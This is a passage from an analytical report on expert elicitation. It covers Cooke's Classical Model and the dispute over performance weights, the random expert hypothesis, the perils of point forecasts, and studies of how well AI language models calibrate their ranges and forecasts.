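In 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, performance weights had a higher combined score (calibration times information) than equal weights on the seed questions used to set the weights. This is weak evidence, because the usual version of the method chooses its cut-off to maximise the score on those same questions. The answers to target questions rarely become known, so researchers hold back some of the seed questions as a test.

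Suppose a study has ten seeds. The analyst computes the weights from eight of them, then scores the weighted pool and the equally weighted pool on the other two. The analyst repeats this for all 45 ways of choosing eight seeds from ten and compares the two pools' average combined scores.

The 80/20 split is a compromise. With few seeds in the training set, luck largely determines which expert looks best, and Colson and Cooke found that the weights stabilized only when the training set reached about 70% of the seeds. But a larger training set leaves fewer test questions, and with only two, the calibration score can take only five values.

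Performance weights did better in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights doing better in at least 42 would be about two in ten million. Their combined score was typically 1.63 times that of the other method.

The advantage of performance weighting came entirely from information. On the held-back seeds, the performance-weighted pools had an average calibration score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. In the 33 earlier studies, the performance-weighted pools were about twice as informative as the equal-weight pools, which Cooke and colleagues say corresponds roughly to 90% ranges half as wide.

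Cooke and colleagues call the loss of calibration modest, and it is tiny compared with the differences between individual experts. But an average over such small tests cannot fall far. With two test questions, a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.56, and even one whose 90% ranges contained the truth only half the time would average 0.26. If the medians were unbiased, averages of 0.54 and 0.43 would correspond to coverage of about 88% and 75%. This conversion is rough because the studies had different numbers of test questions. Still, it suggests that the narrower ranges missed the truth noticeably more often, and someone setting a safety margin might reasonably prefer the equally weighted pool.

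The gain also depends heavily on having one good expert. The typical ratio was 2.0 when the method gave all the weight to the best expert and 1.4 when it didn't. It was 2.1 when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5 and 1.2 when it was below. The gain had no clear relation to the number of experts or seeds. In 14 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the weighted pool's scores were identical to the best expert's, which suggests that this expert had all the weight. A panel of AI models with similar calibration would therefore have less to gain from weighting than a human panel with one outstanding member.

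### Whether the differences between experts are real

Equal weighting would be hard to improve on if experts' scores differed only by chance, for example because one expert was tired that day or happened to know about the questions chosen. Cooke and colleagues call this explanation the random expert hypothesis. They test it by scrambling the panel, which means randomly reassigning the answers to each question among the experts.

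The researchers scrambled each panel's answers 1,000 times to create imaginary experts, then compared their scores with those of the real experts. For a panel of 15 experts and ten seed questions, a computer randomly assigns the 15 answers to the first question to 15 imaginary experts, one each, and does the same separately for every other question. Each imaginary expert gets ten answers from a mixture of real people. Scrambling removes any lasting difference between experts but keeps every answer, so the equally weighted pool does not change.

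If experts differ, scrambling should lower the panel's average calibration score, because the score falls steeply as misses accumulate. Suppose one expert's ranges miss two of ten true values and another's miss eight. Their scores are about 0.83 and nearly zero, so the average is about 0.41. If scrambling gives each imaginary expert five misses, both score about 0.014.

Under the random expert hypothesis, the real panel's average score should exceed the 95th percentile of its scrambled versions in about 2.45 of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, and the probability of that happening by chance is less than one in ten trillion. The real panels' scores were also more spread out than scrambling could explain. Nane and Cooke later repeated the test and extended it to point estimates. In 38 of the 49 studies, the best point forecaster in the real panel beat the typical best forecaster in the scrambled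 ones, so the ability to put a median near the truth also carries over from one question to the next.

This is strong evidence that experts really differ in most panels, but not in all. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the hypothesis may be true in about a fifth of the studies, because the p-values for average calibration add up to 10.64. The share could be higher. The p-values would average one half in panels where the hypothesis is true, so a total of 10.64 is compatible with as many as 21 such panels.

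The test also does not show what the lasting difference is. An expert who habitually gives wide ranges will score consistently better on calibration than one who gives narrow ranges, even if both know the same amount. If the answers to seed questions are correlated, one lucky guess can also look like a lasting skill. Calleo examines this problem in a reanalysis of 45 studies.

Rejecting the random expert hypothesis does not rule out equal weighting. Cooke and colleagues argue that it does, on the grounds that equal weights can be as good as performance weights only if the hypothesis is true. But experts may truly differ while ten seeds are too few to show reliably who is better, and errors in the weights can then reduce accuracy more than the weighting improves it. Economists have often found that a simple average of forecasts beats weights estimated from past performance for this reason.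 The held-out results are better evidence for performance weights than the scrambling test, although the scrambling test is statistically more powerful.

Two other analyses seem to show that the choice of expert hardly matters, but the first misses differences in how often experts' ranges contain the truth. For every answer in the ice-sheet study, Nane and Cooke calculated the percentile of the expert's distribution at which the truth fell. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variance in these percentiles, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. This comparison between experts depends on their average percentiles, which show only whether their estimates tend to be too high or too low. Two experts in the study had averages of 0.49 and 0.50, although the first expert's ranges contained 3 of the 16 true values and the second's contained 12.

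Lin and Wang, in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, pose a greater challenge because they measured overconfidence itself. They compared the experts' actual errors with the errors that the experts' own distributions implied. Overconfidence varied less between experts than between questions, and the differences between experts were also smaller than the chance variation in the true values. Lin and Wang concluded that using seed questions to find better experts would probably help little. Part of the answer is that a hard question is hard for the whole panel, so its difficulty largely cancels out when an analyst compares the members. Chance variation remains, and only more seed questions can reduce it. Cooke and colleagues did find that real panels differed more clearly from scrambled ones in studies with more seed questions.

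An analyst could use scrambling to check a panel of AI personas before weighting them. If five personas share one base model and scrambling their answers leaves the panel's scores unchanged, the analyst has no evidence of lasting differences that would justify weighting them differently. A model can answer hundreds of seed questions, so this test could be much more sensitive for personas than for people.

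### Point forecasts

The Delft data suggest that analysts should ask experts for ranges even when they want only a best guess. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, because a few very high guesses pulled it up. The median of the experts' pooled distributions was close to 200, with or without performance weights.

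Across 570 seed questions, averaging the experts' medians typically produced 1.46 times the error of the equally weighted pool's median and 1.65 times the error of the performance-weighted pool's median. Cooke and colleagues describe these as improvements of 46% and 65%, but a ratio of 1.65 means that the error fell by about 39%. Most of that reduction came from eliciting and pooling whole distributions. Performance weights reduced the equally weighted pool's error by only a little over a tenth, and the researchers measured that reduction on the same seed questions they had used to set the weights.

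Individual point forecasts can be very wrong. Nane and Cooke calculated each expert's average error as a multiple of the true value. It was at least 2 for 200 of the 526 experts, and the largest was over a million. The most extreme figures are partly due to the measure, which is unstable when the true value is close to zero. But many hazard questions are about probabilities and rates close to zero, so the measure would be unstable for them too.

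In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) argues that the errors have a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are common enough to dominate an average. Averages usually become more stable as the sample grows, but with a sufficiently fat tail they never do. For the Cauchy distribution, the average of a thousand draws is as erratic as a single draw. Cooke found that adding experts or making the panel more diverse made averaged point forecasts worse, but improved the calibration of the result when experts gave probability distributions.

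Cooke concludes that analysts should not combine point estimates from several experts by any method. The argument is most convincing for averages. A few absurd guesses barely affect the median of a large panel, but the median does not protect against most of the panel erring in the same direction. In the ice-sheet study, 14 of the 20 experts gave a 95% quantile that was below the true answer to one question.

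Skill at point forecasts is also largely separate from skill at stating uncertainty. The table gives the median results across the 49 studies for two kinds of pool and for the expert in each panel with the lowest average point error. The optimised pool uses item weights and the best-scoring cut-off. Its results overstate its performance because they come from the same seed questions that set its weights.

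| | Equal weights | Optimised performance weights | Best point forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration score | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Information score | 0.49 | 1.09 | 1.85 |
| Average error as a multiple of the truth | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The forecasters whose best guesses were most accurate gave ranges that were much too narrow. An analyst who chose an AI model for the accuracy of its best guesses could easily end up with the same problem.

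### The dispute over performance weights

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how well performance weights would do on questions that had not been used to set them, and Cooke (2008) agreed that this was the most important issue Clemen had raised. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recomputed the weights from the rest and used the reweighted pool to predict the answer to the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, and a result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in five. Lin and Cheng then ran similar tests on more of the early studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40.

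Cooke replies that removing one seed question at a time is unfair to performance weights, because it gives more weight to whoever did badly on the removed question. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert puts the probability of heads at 0.8, the other puts it at 0.2, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. On the full record, the experts deserve equal weight, and the pooled probability of heads is 0.5. If one tail is removed, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pooled probability of the removed tail is only 0.32. When all ten tosses are predicted this way, the likelihood of the record is about a hundredth of its likelihood under equal weights.

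The example shows a real bias, but also a weakness in the weights. If the coin is fair, the two experts are equally wrong, yet any odd number of tosses will favour one of them by at least four to one. The next toss goes against that expert half the time. The weighted pool therefore does worse on new tosses, on average, than the equally weighted one, and the test does not cause that part of the loss.

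Errors in computer code have made the dispute harder to settle. In Cooke's comparison, Lin and Cheng's figures often differ from the standard software's, even for scores on the full set of seeds. For a study of space debris, Lin and Cheng gave the performance-weighted pool a combined score of 0.000006, while the standard software gave it 0.25. Their finding that performance weighting has no advantage is therefore weak evidence.

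Flandoli and colleagues (2011) drew random training sets from five datasets and generally found better calibration with performance weights than with equal weights. Cooke reports that their code also had faults, but correcting them did not help the case for performance weights, which he favors. In Flandoli and colleagues' results for the Vesuvius data, the two methods had almost the same combined score, 0.377 for performance weights and 0.365 for equal weights. With the checked code, the scores were 0.231 and 0.380, clearly favoring equal weights. That test used only half of the 16 seeds for training. When 80% were used, performance weights scored closer to equal weights but still lower.

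Another objection is that Cooke judges his method by its own standard. The combined score, which is the product of calibration and information, both sets the weights and determines which pool wins. Holding back seed questions prevents the method from fitting the answers, but it does not show that the combined score is what a decision-maker needs. Equal weights won the held-out comparison when the pools were scored on calibration alone.

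Clemen suggested measuring how close the pool's median comes to the truth. Eggstaff and colleagues applied this measure to 62 studies, using nearly every possible division of the seeds into training and test sets. The performance-weighted median was closer in 74% of 75 million predictions. These predictions overlap heavily and come from only 62 studies, so their number adds little certainty, but the result does show an advantage on a measure not used to set the weights. Nane and Cooke note, however, that Flandoli and colleagues got more accurate point estimates from an alternative scoring rule than from performance weights.

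Hemming and colleagues scored their reef groups on both the Classical Model's measures and simpler ones, such as coverage and the width of the ranges. Compared with equal weights, performance weights did little to improve the pool's calibration or coverage, but they narrowed its ranges by about 10% of the span of the group's answers. In some groups, the best estimates from the optimised weights were less accurate than the median individual's. They conclude that performance weights can improve a pool but are not guaranteed to. They scored the pools on the same questions they had used to set the weights, so the improvement on new questions could be smaller.

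The weights can be very unstable. In the ice-sheet study, Cooke and colleagues computed them from every set of 13 of the 16 seed questions, 560 sets in all. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight in at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1. Each of those seven could determine the whole result or have no effect on it, depending on which three questions the analyst left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation therefore supports the method in general, not the particular weights a study uses.

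Much of this instability comes from optimising the cut-off, which leaves few experts with any weight. The calibration score is also sensitive to single answers. With 13 seeds, Hemming and colleagues found that one more miss lowered the best possible score from 0.93 to 0.53. A low fixed cut-off would keep more experts and should make the weights steadier, but Colson and Cooke found that optimisation accounted for a good part of the method's advantage on the seeds that set the weights.

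An analyst cannot easily tell in advance when performance weights will fail. In a study of the effectiveness of surgical procedures, performance weights had a combined score of 0.61 on the full set of seeds, compared with 0.36 for equal weights. On held-out seeds, their score was less than half that of equal weights. The best individual expert had a calibration score of only 0.03, which was one warning sign. Colson and Cooke suggest comparing the two methods on held-out seeds in every study and considering equal weights when performance weights score lower. With ten seeds, that decision would depend on tests of two questions each.

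## How well AI models state their own uncertainty

Human experts' 90% ranges usually contain the true value only 50% to 60% of the time. In similar tests of many language models, most were overconfident too. But the results vary from ranges that are slightly too narrow to ranges that miss the true value nine times in ten. Much of this variation comes from differences between models and between questions, and some of the rest comes from how the analyst elicits a distribution from the model.

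### Asking, sampling and reading probabilities

The simplest method is to ask the model for numbers, as an analyst would ask a person. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tried asking for five quantiles, a mean and standard deviation, and the parameters of a named distribution. Parameters are easy to get wrong. For example, a lognormal distribution, which suits prices and company sizes, takes the logarithm of the median as a parameter, so the prompt has to warn the model that entering 30 for a price of $30 would give a median of $10 trillion.

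An analyst can also ask for a single best guess many times and treat the spread of the answers as the distribution. The answers differ because a language model draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to a list of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the answers are nearly all the same. The width of the distribution therefore depends on the temperature the analyst chooses. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, suggest trying several temperatures on questions with known answers and keeping the one with the best interval score, but they did not test this because it needs so many samples. Even at the right temperature, a model that has learned a wrong figure may repeat it a hundred times, and the analyst could not tell from the narrow spread that the figure is wrong.

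Some companies let users see the token probabilities, which removes the need to sample. Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for the power of ten closest to the answer and read off the probability of each whole number. They formed a 90% range by taking the most probable numbers until their combined probability passed 90%. These ranges contained the truth 85% of the time, compared with 63% when the model stated a 90% range itself. For 99% ranges, the figures were 90% and 64%.

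Reading token probabilities takes almost no extra computation, but the answer has to fit in one token, and only one of the three commercial models tested gave access to enough of them. Ranges built from token probabilities contained the true answer more often than stated ranges, but they were also wider. Their interval score, where lower is better, was worse at the 90% level (33 against 28) but better at the 99% level (191 against 238).

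Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which makes token probabilities harder to use. By the time such a model reaches its answer, the reasoning has usually settled on a number, and that number has a probability close to one. Epstein and colleagues measure the effect as

H(Y | X) − E[H(Y | X, R)],

where X is the question, Y the answer, R the reasoning, and H the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. H(Y | X) is the spread over every chain of reasoning the model might have written. E[H(Y | X, R)] is the average spread that remains once the model has written one particular chain. If different chains lead to different numbers, the gap is large, and an analyst has to ask several times to see the model's full uncertainty.

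### What changes the result

Most changes of wording matter little. Renda and colleagues found that accuracy and calibration did not differ importantly between the three ways of asking for numbers, or when they changed the model's general instructions, temperature or reasoning effort. They tested only two models, both now old.

Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024), in *Had enough of experts?*, told models to answer as an expert, a non-expert or a conference of experts, with and without the SHELF procedure. Some models gave distributions with heavier tails when playing an expert. But telling a model which kind of psychologist to be had no noticeable effect, which is a reason for caution when building a panel from personas.

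Naming a confidence level in the prompt helps models give ranges that contain the truth more often. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked models to forecast quantities. When the prompt gave no level, GPT-5.4's ranges contained the truth 68% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6's 67% of the time. When the prompt asked for 90% ranges, these figures rose to 75% and 74%, still short of the target. The paper also tested three models at 80%, 90% and 95%, and the share of ranges containing the truth fell further short of the target as the level rose.

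Evidence is mixed on whether models state their uncertainty better at higher reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long they reason before answering. In Qin and Andriushchenko's tests, moving from low to high effort raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but slightly lowered GPT-5.1's. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge their chances of being right, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting but did not improve further at high effort.

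Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found no consistent effect of reasoning effort across nine models. They also found that comparisons between effort levels can mislead. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner often used up its allowance before answering and gave no valid answer to 89% of the questions. Its median error on the rest was 6%, compared with about 25% at higher effort, probably because the questions it answered were easier.

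Models can make new errors when they follow a whole elicitation procedure designed for people. In the summer of 2025, an elicitation researcher put SHELF's questions to ten models, five times each, and told them to use only a dossier of evidence. The models estimated the length of the largest living giant squid and how much mortality in the UK would fall if air pollution met World Health Organization guidelines. Every model gave coherent first judgments, and the final medians for the squid ranged from about 12 to 18 metres, a spread that human experts might also show. But when asked to check and revise their numbers as part of the procedure, about half of the models sometimes made changes that contradicted their own reasoning. Nobody knows the true answer to either question, so the test could show whether models can follow SHELF but not whether they are calibrated.

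### FermiEval and the truncated-belief hypothesis

The Classical Model scores ranges for quantities, so tests of such ranges are the most relevant to whether an AI model could earn weight as an expert. Epstein and colleagues built a test called FermiEval from 1,000 rough-estimate questions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). Three small commercial models gave ranges with powers of ten as endpoints.

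On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the truth only about 65% of the time. Coverage also hardly rose with the stated confidence level. GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained the truth 63% of the time, its 95% ranges 59% and its 99% ranges 64%.

Epstein and colleagues explain this with their "perception tunnel" hypothesis. Suppose the evidence available to a model implies a distribution F for the answer. On each attempt, the model uses only a slice of F, containing a fixed share β of the probability, as if it were the whole distribution. The slice starts at a random point, so one attempt may leave out mostly the upper tail and the next mostly the lower. A range requested at level 1 − α then contains a share (1 − α)β of F. If F is well calibrated, that share is also the coverage. With β = 0.65, the coverage would be 59% for 90% ranges, 62% for 95% ranges and 64% for 99% ranges, close to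 the actual results.

If the hypothesis is right, an analyst can recover the full distribution by asking repeatedly. For 90% ranges, the analyst would take the 5% quantile of all the lower ends and the 95% quantile of all the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues prove that these converge on the true 5% and 95% quantiles of F, whatever β is. The lower end of each range falls at a percentile of F that is uniformly distributed between αβ/2 and 1 − β + αβ/2. The α/2 quantile of that uniform distribution is

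αβ/2 + (α/2)(1 − β) = α/2.

The hypothesis also implies that repeated requests should produce visibly different ranges. With β = 0.65, the lower end of a 90% range should vary between the 3rd and 38th percentiles of F. This is easy to check, but Epstein and colleagues present the hypothesis as an assumption and do not test this prediction. If a model gives nearly the same range every time, its ranges must be too narrow for another reason. One possible reason, which would also keep coverage flat, is that the model treats "90%" and "99%" as near synonyms, as O'Hagan's course participants did with "95% confident" and "almost sure".

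### Correcting ranges with conformal prediction

An analyst can correct overconfident ranges without knowing what causes the overconfidence. The method, called conformal prediction, uses n questions with known answers. For each one, the analyst calculates how far the truth y fell outside the model's range from L to U:

sᵢ = max(Lᵢ − yᵢ, yᵢ − Uᵢ).

The result is negative if the truth was inside the range. The analyst sorts these values from smallest to largest and takes the kth, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. If that value is q, every new range becomes

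[L − q, U + q].

With 99 questions and a target of 90%, k is 90, so q is the 90th smallest value. FermiEval measures ranges in powers of ten, so a q of 2 would divide the lower end by 100 and multiply the upper end by 100. The corrected range contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α, however poor the model is, provided the new question is exchangeable with those used for the correction. Roughly, this means the new question could just as well have been one of them.

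In FermiEval, the correction brought every model's coverage close to its target. It also reduced the average interval score for 99% ranges by 59%, which means the better coverage more than made up for the wider ranges.

The guarantee applies to the average over many questions. The formula adds the same amount to every range, whether it was already wide enough or far too narrow. High confidence levels also need many questions with known answers, because k cannot be larger than n. A 95% range needs at least 19 and a 99% range at least 99. Exchangeability is the weakest assumption for a hazard question, since the analyst is asking it because it differs from the questions with known answers.

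### Ranges from newer models

FermiEval tested small models that are now old. Hobor and colleagues asked eleven newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 95% ranges on 400 population statistics about personality traits, health and jobs. The ranges contained the true value 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Larger models did better, with 43% for Claude Opus 4.5 and just under 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

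The wording of the questions may explain part of this very low coverage. One question asks for the percentage of Germans who are "extremely high in Conscientiousness", with a 95% confidence interval, but does not define "extremely high". To a statistician, a confidence interval for a survey percentage reflects only sampling error, which for 500 respondents is at most about 4 percentage points either way. A model that interpreted the request this way would give a narrow range even if its estimate was very uncertain.

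The models also underestimated health statistics. On questions from an American health survey, their median estimate was 18%, while the true median was 40%. Hobor and colleagues think that models default to low figures when they are unsure. If models do the same with hazard questions, they will underestimate how often harm occurs.

In a small trial, web search made the estimates worse overall. Models with search were closer to the truth than the same models without it on only 40% of questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error more than doubled.

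Hobor and colleagues corrected the ranges with a form of conformal prediction that depends on how wide each range is. For a best estimate ŷ, the score is

sᵢ = |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / (Uᵢ − Lᵢ),

and the corrected range is ŷ ± q(U − L). This brought coverage close to 95% in most cases, with q typically between 2 and 5. They describe this as making the ranges two to five times as wide, but the formula adds q full widths on each side, so the corrected ranges were four to ten times as wide.

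The correction also relied on little data. Each model had at most 30 calibration questions per subject, and with so few, q is just the largest score. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 questions, but 15 can guarantee only 15/16 coverage, or about 94%.

Qin and Andriushchenko found much better coverage. They asked eleven models for 90% ranges on 1,000 quantities reported between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and let the models search news articles from January to August 2025. The ranges contained the true value 79% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 76% for Grok 4, 75% for GPT-5.4 and 62% for the weakest model. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company.

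Some of these questions were easy, however, because the answer was already public. One published example was about a climate finance pledge that governments had agreed in November 2024, and another was about the death toll of an air crash in June 2025. Coverage was about 86% when models took one round of searching and reasoning but 65% when they took five, probably because they searched more on harder questions. Coverage also fell as the true value rose. For most models, it was above 80% for values between 1 and 10 but below 65% for values above 100,000.

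A model's range can be wide and still miss the true value. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can predict how well algorithms will perform. GPT-5's ranges contained the truth 15% of the time and Claude's 39%, compared with 37% for randomly generated ranges. The models' ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the statistical uncertainty in the true values, so many missed because they were in the wrong place. Conformal prediction could reach the target coverage, but only with ranges too wide to be useful.

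Renda and colleagues compared the models' knowledge with small samples of data. They asked the models for 178 statistics that were unlikely to appear in any text, such as the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain blood mercury level. The models' distributions were roughly as informative as five observations. On health questions, the estimate from OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than a sample of 5 people in 74% of cases, but closer than a sample of 30 people in only 38%. Combining the model's distribution with a sample still usually gave a better estimate than the sample alone.

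Calibration in these tests depended on the subject. On company finance questions, even the best models needed three standard deviations on either side of the mean to capture 80% of the true values, while a calibrated normal distribution needs about 1.3. On salary questions, the models' distributions were too wide. An analyst who widened every range to correct for the company finance results would make the salary ranges worse.

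Earlier studies compared models' distributions with those of human experts or with data. Selby and colleagues asked models about typical correlations in psychology and found that their distributions had little in common with those of six researchers. Several models put most of the probability near the two extremes, which makes little sense for a typical correlation. For December weather in 25 cities, predictions based on two days of data were often better than those from a model's distribution.

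Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, asked three models how strongly various factors affect heart disease and the strength of concrete. The models got the direction of every effect right. Each model gave a narrow and a wide set of prior distributions and expressed more confidence in the narrow set. But for heart disease, Claude's and Gemini's narrow distributions fitted the data worse than their wide ones, so a model's stated confidence is also an unreliable guide to which of its answers to trust. ChatGPT's wide distributions were so wide that they were of little use.

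### Confidence in answers

Published Brier scores for models are usually the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is half the score that Nane and Cooke's version gives. A model that always gives a probability of 50% scores 0.25 on the published scale.

In many tests, researchers ask models how confident they are in answers that can be checked. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models and found that their confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are.

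In one test, models guessed the age at which an American of a given sex and minimum age would die, then stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supplied the true probability. The models put the probability of being within one year at 34% on average, when it was actually 10%. Across the whole test, however, models that reason before answering stated an average probability of 53.5%, close to the true average of 54.2%. The other models stated an average of 66.5%, against a true average of 52.8%. Life tables are very well documented, so the subject favoured the models.

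Newer models are not always better calibrated. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers at least 90% confidence. Its confidence in these answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same confidence range, with average confidence and accuracy both about 95%. When the evidence was harder to find, its average confidence was 94% and its accuracy was 89%.

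Overconfidence can be far worse on problems that nobody has solved. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra how likely it was to settle each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average answer was 62%, but it settled only 10% of them. Its Brier score was 0.351, while a forecaster who said 10% every time would have scored about 0.09. Forecasting one's own mathematical ability is an unusual task, but as with many hazard questions, there are few past cases to learn from.

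### Forecasts of events

Models have improved quickly at forecasting events. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters.

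By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. For the best system, from Cassi AI, the p-value for the difference was 0.41. That system breaks each question into parts, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

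ForecastBench uses two kinds of questions. Some come from data series such as share prices, where models can quickly look up how often similar changes have happened. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and often concern one-off events. Superforecasters led on these market questions earlier in 2026, by 80.3 to 75.8 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By July, Cassi's system ranked above them on market questions too.

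Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. The firm points out in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from 2024, so comparing them with newer AI forecasts requires a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts this limitation and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

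Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters see the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than that price, and none reliably beat it after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A system that copied the price would do about as well as either, so these questions are a poor test of independent judgment.

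A summer 2026 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, with ten professional forecasters and 274 bots, avoided the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935), though individual professionals still took the top four places. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

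Models do much worse without current information. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tests 15 models on 208 prediction-market questions using only what they learned in training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.273, worse than answering 50% every time. Yet about 68% of the time, it gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not. The model had useful information, but its probabilities were too extreme.

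It is unclear how well the success of the best forecasting systems carries over to hazard questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI at least equal to top human forecasters on traditional questions, but he lists conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens, among the remaining challenges. Many hazard questions call for such forecasts, including the one about ransomware attacks on hospitals. Hazard questions also usually have no market price to copy, and a search may find few similar cases.

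### People and models side by side

Coverage is hard to compare when some studies use 90% ranges and others use 95%. A rough solution is to assume that errors follow a normal distribution and calculate how much wider the ranges would have to be to contain the truth as often as they should. A 90% range should extend 1.64 standard deviations on either side of the centre. A range that contains the truth only half the time extends 0.67, so it would have to be 2.4 times as wide. The table gives these multiples in brackets. Real errors often have fatter tails than a normal distribution, so the true multiples may be larger.

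| Test | People | AI models | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 90% ranges | Typically about 50% (2.4×); 54–60% in the ice-sheet study (2.0–2.2×) | 62–79% (1.3–1.9×), Qin and Andriushchenko | Low: different questions, and the models could search the news |
| Coverage of 95% ranges | Perhaps as low as 65% (2.1×), O'Hagan | 9–44% (3.4–17×), Hobor and colleagues | Low: different questions, and the models had no evidence to consult |
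| Brier score for confidence in answers | 0.105 for one person, *ConfidenceBench* | 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 | Moderate: same test, but only one person |
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | Superforecasters' median forecasts from 2024 | Cassi AI statistically level | Moderate: similar types of question, but forecasts from different years |
| Metaculus tournament, summer 2026 | Ten professionals ahead by 0.26 points, Wilson | Team of the ten best bots | High: same tournament, though the bots are specialised systems |

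The Metaculus tournament is the fairest comparison, but it measures forecasts made with access to current information. In *ConfidenceBench*, the person and Claude Opus 4.6 reached similar scores. Claude answered more questions correctly (76% versus 70.5%), but the person's confidence was slightly better calibrated.

We can't tell from the rows on ranges whether models state their uncertainty better than people do, because the models and the human experts answered different kinds of questions. The models in Qin and Andriushchenko's study could search a news archive, and the share of their ranges that contained the true answer was closer to their stated confidence than a typical human expert's. Models asked about obscure population statistics, with nothing to consult, were further from their stated confidence than the typical expert. The human experts, who took part in the Delft studies, answered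 questions chosen for their own fields.

Comparing calibration scores from the Classical Model would not solve this problem, because the same share of misses gives a far lower score over 1,000 questions than over ten. An analyst comparing people with models should give both the same number of questions or compare their coverage.

None of these studies asked people and models for ranges on the same questions with the same evidence. Such a test would take little work with the Delft database, which already contains the human experts' answers. But the database's true values are public, and a model may have been trained on them.

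## Choosing test questions for a model that may have read the answers

It is fairly easy to find seed questions whose answers human experts do not know, because few people remember the figures in an obscure table. But a language model's training data may include the table, the report it came from, or a news story that quoted it. If the model can search the web, it may find the answer with a single query.

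A model that recalls the answers to test questions can score high on both calibration and information, especially if its recall is approximate. For example, a model might remember ten percentages to within about a point and give 90% ranges two points wide. If 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values fall in the four bins, its calibration score is 0.83, the same as that of the security specialist in the earlier example. But its information score on a scale of 0 to 100 is about 3.2, compared with the specialist's 0.13, so the model gets 96% of the weight on a hazard question for which it has no answer to recall.

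Approximate recall is common. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested models on 100 past events from the prediction market Kalshi and found that they often recalled roughly what happened but not exactly when. Recall was most reliable for entertainment and poor for politics and the weather. Recall of well-known statistics can be exact. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o could give past American unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point and the closing level of the S&P 500 on particular days.

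Even a faint memory distorts a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat a contaminated forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast and the true outcome, with a share w for the outcome. The error then shrinks by a factor of 1 − w and the Brier score by (1 − w)², so the model gains a share

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

of what full knowledge would have given it. With w = 0.5 the gain is already 75%. For example, an honest forecast of 40% for an event that happened has a squared error of 0.36. Halfway to the truth is 70%, with a squared error of 0.09.

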